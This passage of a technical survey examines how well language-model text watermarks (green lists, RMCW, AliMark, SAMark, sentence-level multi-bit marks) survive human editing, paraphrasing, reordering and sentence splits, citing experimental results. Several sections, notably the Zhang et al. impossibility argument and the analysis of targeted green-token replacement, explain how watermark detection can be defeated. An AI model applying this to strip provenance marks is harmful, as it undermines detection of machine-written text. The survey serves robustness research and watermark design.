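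The rates in the table avoid this problem because Wang and colleagues set the thresholds from the scores of human texts. A provider would have to do the same for its own kind of text. Wang and colleagues warn that a change of model, tokenizer, subject or text length may require new calibration.

### Secrecy and payload

Because the bins never change, a token keeps its symbol wherever an editor moves it. Provatas and colleagues note that a fixed split of the vocabulary roughly doubles the provable edit tolerance of a green list, compared with a split that depends on the preceding token. A fixed split also makes the key easier to work out from many outputs. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) describes the fixed green list as highly robust but vulnerable to reverse engineering. RMCW's target bin changes from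 token to token, which should make reverse engineering harder, unless every text uses the same grid. Reusing the grid would leave the same kind of pattern as a fixed index string. Since the detector doesn't need the seed, the provider could draw a new one for each text.

RMCW detects only whether a mark is present. The ten coefficients could hold about 40 bits, enough for a user number, and Berlekamp–Welch recovers part of that information from every good window before the detector discards it. But shifting the grid produces another valid codeword with different coefficients, so if the start of the text is unknown, a decoder could confuse up to 289 payloads with one another. A multi-bit version would have to avoid payloads that are shifts of each other and assemble the right payload from fragments whose rows are unknown.

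## How real rewriting differs from the channel models

In the tests of RMCW, paraphrasing damaged all four watermarks more than deletions or synonym replacements did. Wang and colleagues used a program to make the deletions and synonym replacements at a chosen rate, which is close to how coding theorists model a channel. People and paraphrasing software instead change some sentences heavily and leave others alone, move passages, and choose each replacement to suit its context.

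### What people change

In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked 81 people to edit short drafts by a language model, such as apology letters and wedding vows, until the drafts sounded like their own writing. The average edited stretch was 77 characters, or roughly a dozen words. Many edits changed a single word or punctuation mark, but a long tail of larger edits, some of which added whole paragraphs, raised the average.

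Two of the drafts, printed with their edited versions, show how unevenly the changes are spread. The editor of the wedding vows made 14 word edits in 151 words, a rate of 9%, but all in five places. Of the draft's 140 stretches of twelve consecutive words, 93 survive, or 66%. If each word had changed independently at the same rate, only about 31% would have survived. In the apology letter, the edits amount to 32% of the draft's length, and about three quarters of them are in two sentences that the editor rewrote and extended.

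Professional writers mostly replace text. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, recorded 8,035 edits that 18 trained writers made to 1,057 model-written paragraphs. They classed 74% as replacements, 18% as deletions and 8% as insertions. But a replacement could make the text up to 40 characters longer or shorter, so many replacements must also have shifted the words after them. The writers made more edits to paragraphs they rated lower, with an average of 10.2 for those rated 2 out of 10 and 2.4 for those rated 10.

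Editors also find it hard to limit their changes. For *Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024), experienced editors corrected and polished 2,187 model-written answers. The guidelines recommended changing 20–40% of each text, but the average was 70%. Some editors said that rewriting a whole section could work better than repairing parts of it. The 70% figure comes from a text-comparison program and isn't an edit distance, but it is far above the share of edited tokens, 8.5%, for which Qu and colleagues could prove recovery.

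### What language models change

Artemova and colleagues gave the same answers to two language models, mostly with the same recommended limit. GPT-4o changed 60% of the text on average and Llama-3.1-70B changed 80%. These figures may be too high. In the two categories with the longest drafts, the drafts averaged 250 and 306 tokens, but both models' versions averaged between 112 and 116. Such similar lengths suggest that an output cap cut many of the versions short.

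*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) avoids part of this problem by comparing how often each word occurs before and after revision. Its measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word frequencies diverge. When people revised essays, the divergence was typically between 0.2 and 0.3. When a Claude model revised them with the same kind of expert feedback, the average was 0.476. Word order does not affect this measure, so the model must have replaced more of the vocabulary than people did.

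Paraphrasing preserves meaning much better than wording. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) used the model Qwen2.5-7B to paraphrase watermarked texts and measured similarity in meaning with BERTScore, scaled so that unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts score 1. A paraphrase scored 0.63 against its original, while two separate answers to the same prompt scored only 0.13 against each other. Yet the paraphrasing cut watermark detection to 35% of texts from one model and 57% from another.

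Paraphrasers may also shorten a text drastically. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and DIPPER paraphrase texts of 1,000 tokens. DIPPER returned about 800 tokens and GPT-3.5 about 300. Shortening a text from 1,000 tokens to 300 takes at least 700 deletions, a larger share than any binary code of positive rate can correct in the worst case.

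### Twenty deletions, scattered or together

Clustering can help or hurt a watermark, depending on how the detector works. Suppose an editor deletes 20 tokens from a 200-token text made up of 20 blocks of ten. If the deletions fall at random, each block has a 34% chance of staying intact, whereas a single cut of 20 consecutive tokens touches only two or three blocks.

| | 20 scattered deletions | One cut of 20 tokens |
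|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | 20 | 20 |
| Intact blocks, on average | 7 | 17 |
| Intact blocks still in their original position, on average | 0.5 | 9 |
| Surviving pairs of neighbouring tokens, out of 199 | 161 | 178 |

The cut does less damage than the scattered deletions in every row below the first, although the edit distance is the same. The scattered deletions shift the intact blocks by varying amounts, so the detector has to find each one separately. The cut shifts every block after it by the same 20 tokens, so one correct guess of the shift recovers them all.

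But a detector that doesn't search that far, such as BREW or CORE-BREW at its default setting, loses them all. *Lagrange Interpolation-Based Multi-Bit Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of the worst case, in which an insertion or deletion before the first block shifts the whole text. A detector with fixed block positions failed to recover the watermark from any of 6,507 texts, whatever the size of the edit. A version that slid along the text recovered the 20-bit payload in about 81% of cases.

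A model with a fixed error rate can't represent the difference between the two columns of the table. Representing it would require measurements like those by Baumler and colleagues, who studied only personal writing.

### Moved passages

Edit distance is even less informative when an editor reorders the text. If a text consists of 200 distinct tokens and an editor swaps its two halves, the longest common subsequence of the old and new versions is one of the halves, so the insertion-deletion distance is 200 + 200 − 2 × 100 = 200. The distance is still 200 if substitutions are allowed, the same as between the original and a text of 200 entirely different words.

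But the swap breaks only the middle one of the 199 pairs of neighbouring tokens. It would barely affect the green-list watermark or the Reed–Solomon scheme by Qu and colleagues, while a decoder that moves through a codeword in one direction would lose about half the text. The number and length of the pieces the editor moved are enough to predict both results, without the edit distance.

Other measures treat a moved passage as a small change. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) proposes one based on data compression. A compression program can describe a long copied passage with a short reference to its earlier occurrence, so moving the passage adds little to the distance. The researchers tested the measure on 800 answers that four accounting experts had edited, with the time for each edit recorded. A robustness theorem that used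 such a distance would fit watermarks based on pairs or short windows of tokens better than the existing theorems do.

Some experiments already test rearrangement separately from other edits. *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts* (2026) tests three kinds of damage: random edits, edits aimed at the strongest watermark evidence, and reordering of whole blocks.

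### Changes that depend on the words

Human editors read the text to decide where to change it, whereas a random-edit model places edits at random. When Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu gave the same 50 paragraphs to three writers, the passages the writers chose to edit overlapped considerably, with an average precision of 0.57 (1 would mean full agreement). Across the whole collection, 28% of the edits addressed awkward wording and 17% addressed clichés.

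Replacing clichés and fixing awkward wording could affect a watermark differently. A cliché is often a phrase to which the model assigned high probability. Such phrases carry little of the signal, so replacing them barely weakens detection. Awkward wording may result from the watermark itself, since a strong tilt makes the model output a less natural word from the favoured class. An editor who restores the natural word then removes a token that carries the signal.

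For example, suppose a text of 200 tokens contains 160 green ones under a fixed green list, where chance would give 100. If an editor replaces 20 tokens at random, on average 16 of them are green and about ten of the replacements are green too, so the count falls only to 154. If the editor instead replaces 20 green words that were chosen only because of the tilt with more natural words that are all red, the count falls to 140. The same number of edits then removes more than three times as much of the surplus over chance. The writers in these studies edited text without a watermark, so it is unclear how strong this effect is in practice.

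Personal habits also make edits depend on one another. One participant in Baumler and colleagues' study changed "behavior" and "realize" to their British spellings, and others removed em dashes or added contractions. Someone with such a habit tends to make the same change throughout a text. If the vocabulary split is fixed, each repetition causes an error in the same direction, so the errors do not cancel out.

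A synonym also has to fit its sentence. The theorem by Mazor and colleagues on random substitutions doesn't cover an editor who changes "assistance" to "help" in one sentence but keeps it in the next because it sounds better there. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu estimate that 30% of the edits that left some text in place changed the meaning, so even a perfect model of synonym choice would miss a large part of what editors do.

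### Why no edit budget covers a full paraphrase

*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) gives a simple example of a guarantee that holds up to a fixed number of edits. Its detector counts the windows of w consecutive tokens that match a pattern. One edit can spoil at most w windows, so detection is certain if there are too few edits to push the count below the threshold. With four-token windows, a 200-token text has 197 windows, and 50 evenly spaced edits can spoil all of them, so no guarantee of this kind can extend beyond an edit rate of 25% at that window length.

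Better codes tolerate more edits, but no code can tolerate every paraphrase. Suppose the vocabulary is split into two classes, so that the text becomes a string of 200 bits. Two unrelated random strings of this length share a subsequence of about 160 bits, so about 80 insertions and deletions turn one into the other. A detector that accepted every string within 80 operations of its codeword would also flag roughly half of all unmarked texts. The detector therefore has to allow fewer than 80 operations, but a paraphraser can replace every word that has an alternative. A paraphrase only has to keep the meaning of the text, and two texts with the same meaning can differ by as many insertions and deletions as two unrelated texts.

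Detection after a paraphrase therefore depends on what the paraphraser happens to keep. Kirchenbauer and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 study that people reuse long words and phrases, and that even a slight surplus of green tokens becomes visible in a long enough text. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and each token is green with probability γ(1 + ε), the detector reaches a threshold z after about

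T = z²(1 − γ) / (ε²γ)

tokens. Halving the surplus ε makes the required text four times as long.

In one test, 14 graduate students tried to remove the watermark while preserving the meaning and length of each passage, with prizes for the best. On average, the detector needed about 800 tokens of rewritten text to find the watermark at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000. The formula implies that about 32% of those tokens were green, compared with the 25% expected in unmarked text (γ). Most emails and school essays are too short for the detector to find such a small difference.

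Measurements of how well watermarks survive paraphrasing programs vary widely. In texts of about 200 tokens that GPT-3.5 had paraphrased, Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that a marked text outscored an unmarked one more than 85% of the time. In *AliMark* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the corresponding figure for a green-list watermark is about 46%, slightly worse than chance. The tests used different models to generate the text, and probably different settings and instructions for the paraphraser. "Paraphrased by GPT-3.5" is therefore a much less precise description of a channel than "10% random deletions".

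### An editor who only has to preserve quality

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved a more general limit, which doesn't depend on how a watermark works. They call a watermark strong if no editor with limited computing power can remove it without noticeably lowering the quality of the text. Under two assumptions, they showed that strong watermarks are impossible:

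- The editor can judge whether a text answers the original request as well as the marked one does.
- The editor can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other.

A detector with few false alarms can flag only a small share of the good answers to a request, because otherwise it would also flag many that people wrote themselves. An editor who has neither the key nor any knowledge of the scheme can still move at random among good answers. After enough of these moves, the text no longer depends on the starting point, and the detector is very unlikely to flag it.

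This applies to every kind of mark, including one embedded in the meaning, since the editor doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student needs an essay that earns the same grade, but it can make a different argument. Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three existing watermarks. For the green list, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual threshold of 4. GPT-4, acting as a judge, only slightly preferred the marked originals to the edited versions.

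The assumptions don't hold for every request. If a request has only one good answer, an attacker can't change the answer without making it worse, but the answer can't carry a watermark either. If a request has several good answers, they may form separate groups that small changes can't connect, and the theorem then doesn't apply. Zhang and colleagues expect the assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, because a model that can write a good answer can usually recognize one.

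They still see uses for what they call weak watermarks, which resist only a stated class of changes, such as a limited number of edits. A weak watermark can help keep model-written text out of training data, trace a particular document, or make cheating more laborious. Many people who edit a text also need to preserve what it says. Someone who forwards a model-written summary of a contract, for example, can't replace it with a different summary of equal quality. When these people edit, a watermark in the meaning of the sentences might survive even if most of the words change.

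### One bit per sentence

Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, put one payload bit in each sentence. They trained two small language models to paraphrase in slightly different ways, and a classifier to recognize which of the two wrote a sentence. To mark a text, the program rewrites each sentence with one paraphraser for a 0 and the other for a 1. The method also works on human-written text. The difference is hard to see. Given ten examples of each kind, GPT classified new sentences correctly only 57% of the time.

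A text of 128 tokens carried 5.6 bits on average, or about one bit per 23 tokens. The table shows how many bits the classifier read correctly and the true-positive rate at 1% false positives. The last two columns are for a version also trained on edited text.

| Edit | Correct bits | Texts detected | Correct bits, extra training | Texts detected, extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6% | 98.0% | – | – |
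| 10% of tokens replaced at random | 91.9% | 86.4% | 93.5% | 91.6% |
| 20% of tokens replaced at random | 86.1% | 51.6% | 91.4% | 78.7% |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 82.1% | 67.4% | 90.0% | 78.1% |
| Paraphrase by Llama-2-7B | 71.4% | 43.9% | 84.9% | 36.8% |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 73.9% | 53.7% | 86.5% | 45.7% |

The extra training raised the share of correct bits after paraphrasing but lowered the detection rate. An unmarked text of six sentences has a 1 in 64 (1.6%) chance of matching a given six-bit string, so even a perfect match isn't enough at a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector also has to use the classifier's confidence in each bit, which the extra training may have affected differently from the share of correct bits.

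The small number of sentences limits the payload even more. If 4.4% of the bits are wrong at random, as in unedited text, a 20-bit user number needs at least 27 sentences, or about 620 tokens. Without extra training, 28.6% of the bits are wrong after the Llama paraphrase, and the minimum rises to 147 sentences, or about 3,400 tokens.

### Sentences that split, merge and disappear

Moving the bits into sentences removes one source of lost synchronization, because adding or deleting a word leaves the sentence boundaries in place. Xu and colleagues therefore use a decoder that reads the sentences in order without realigning them. They expected most paraphrases to keep that order. But the decoder can still lose synchronization if the number of sentences changes. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 web texts for the AliMark study, most of the paraphrases had a different number of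 sentences from the originals.

Suppose six sentences carry the bits 110100, and a paraphraser splits the second one in two. If both halves keep the style of the original sentence, the classifier reads 1110100, and the third, fourth and fifth bits no longer match the original. Merging two sentences leaves one bit where there were two, and dropping a sentence deletes its bit. These are Levenshtein's insertions and deletions, applied to sentences instead of tokens.

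The older codes could help here, because a short text has few sentences and therefore few such edits. The string 110100 is a codeword of the Varshamov–Tenengolts code VT₀(6), whose decoder would repair the split. But VT₀(6) has ten codewords, so six sentences would carry only three whole bits. The repair also requires the classifier to label every sentence correctly. At 85% accuracy, about what Xu and colleagues reached on Llama paraphrases with extra training, all six bits are right only 38% of the time.

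Tying each sentence to the one before it, as the green list does with tokens, works less well because a text has far fewer sentences than tokens. SemStamp, an earlier sentence watermark, uses each sentence to decide which meanings count as green for the next. A ten-sentence text has only nine pairs of neighbouring sentences, and splitting any sentence but the first or last destroys two of them, or 22% of the evidence. Editing a single word destroys two of the 199 token pairs in a 200-token text. In Li and colleagues' tests, randomly deleting a fifth of the sentences lowered SemStamp's detection rate to around 50%, at a false-positive rate of 5%.

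### Aligning sentences

AliMark applies the alignment method of Kuditipudi and colleagues to sentences. A secret sequence assigns eight bits to each sentence. To read the bits from a text, AliMark uses a separate model to turn each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Eight secret directions each divide the space of embeddings in half, and each bit records which side of one division the sentence lies on. The program generates 64 candidates for the next sentence and picks one whose bits most closely match the secret sequence.

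Embedding errors still occur with this many candidates. If the eight bits are random and independent, the chance that at least one of 64 candidates matches all eight is 22%, and the chance that at least one has no more than one wrong bit is 90%.

The detector looks for the lowest-penalty alignment between the text's eight-bit blocks and the secret ones. Pairing two blocks adds one point for each differing bit, and skipping a block adds eight. Suppose a paraphraser drops one sentence and changes two bits in each of the others. From the gap on, the correct alignment adds eight points for the skip and two for every later sentence. Without the skip, each later sentence is paired with an unrelated block, which adds four points on average. The correct alignment therefore has the lower penalty once more than four sentences follow the gap.

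Splits and merges also change what a sentence means, so the detector tries to undo them. It tests the original text, every version with two neighbouring sentences merged, and every version with one sentence split in the middle. For ten sentences, this makes 20 versions. It doesn't test combinations of these changes, so it can undo only one split or merge per text, which Li and colleagues list as a limitation.

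They compared nine watermarks on web texts and book passages. The following table gives the true-positive rate at 1% false positives for four of them, on web texts from OPT-1.3B. Pegasus and Parrot paraphrase one sentence at a time, while DIPPER and GPT-3.5 rewrite the whole text. PMark is another sentence watermark, whose key depends on each sentence's position.

| Watermark | Unedited | Pegasus | Parrot | DIPPER | GPT-3.5 |
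|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 100% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| SemStamp | 84.2% | 47.1% | 53.4% | 14.7% | 12.7% |
| PMark | 94.8% | 78.6% | 88.6% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| AliMark | 99.2% | 69.6% | 83.6% | 37.0% | 36.0% |

PMark did better than AliMark when the paraphraser kept the sentences separate. AliMark was ahead only when the paraphraser could restructure the text, which its alignment is designed to handle. On book passages, AliMark detected 56% of the texts after DIPPER and 60% after GPT-3.5. Restructuring can't be the only difficulty, since AliMark still missed between 40% and 64% of the texts after these two programs. A paraphrase that shifts a sentence's emphasis may also move its embedding across one of the eight divisions.

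### Sentences in any order

A watermark can also be designed not to depend on sentence order. Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *SAMark*, found that reordering lowers the detection rate of position-based sentence watermarks by up to 40%. Their own scheme requires every sentence in a response to fall in the same favoured region of meanings, which the program chooses at the start by randomly picking one side of each secret division. Moving or dropping a sentence then has no effect on the others.

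Merging two sentences should also do little harm. If the embeddings of both sentences lie on the chosen side of a division and the merged sentence's embedding falls between them, it lies on that side too. In AliMark, however, neighbouring sentences have different target bits, and a merged sentence can't match both.

Huo and colleagues report that SAMark achieves true-positive rates of up to 90.2% at 1% false positives after typical paraphrases of whole paragraphs, more than 30% better on average than the strongest earlier method. Generation takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce about 47 tokens for each one in the final text, though this is fewer than the 64 for SemStamp and 100 for PMark. A constant target also pushes the model towards similar sentences, so SAMark filters out candidates that repeat earlier words or ideas.

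The detector isn't given the pattern the program drew, so it has to look for sentences that lie consistently on the same sides. Ordinary writing could also show some of this consistency, because sentences about one subject tend to have similar embeddings. A provider would have to set the threshold using human texts that stay on a single subject as closely as the marked ones do.
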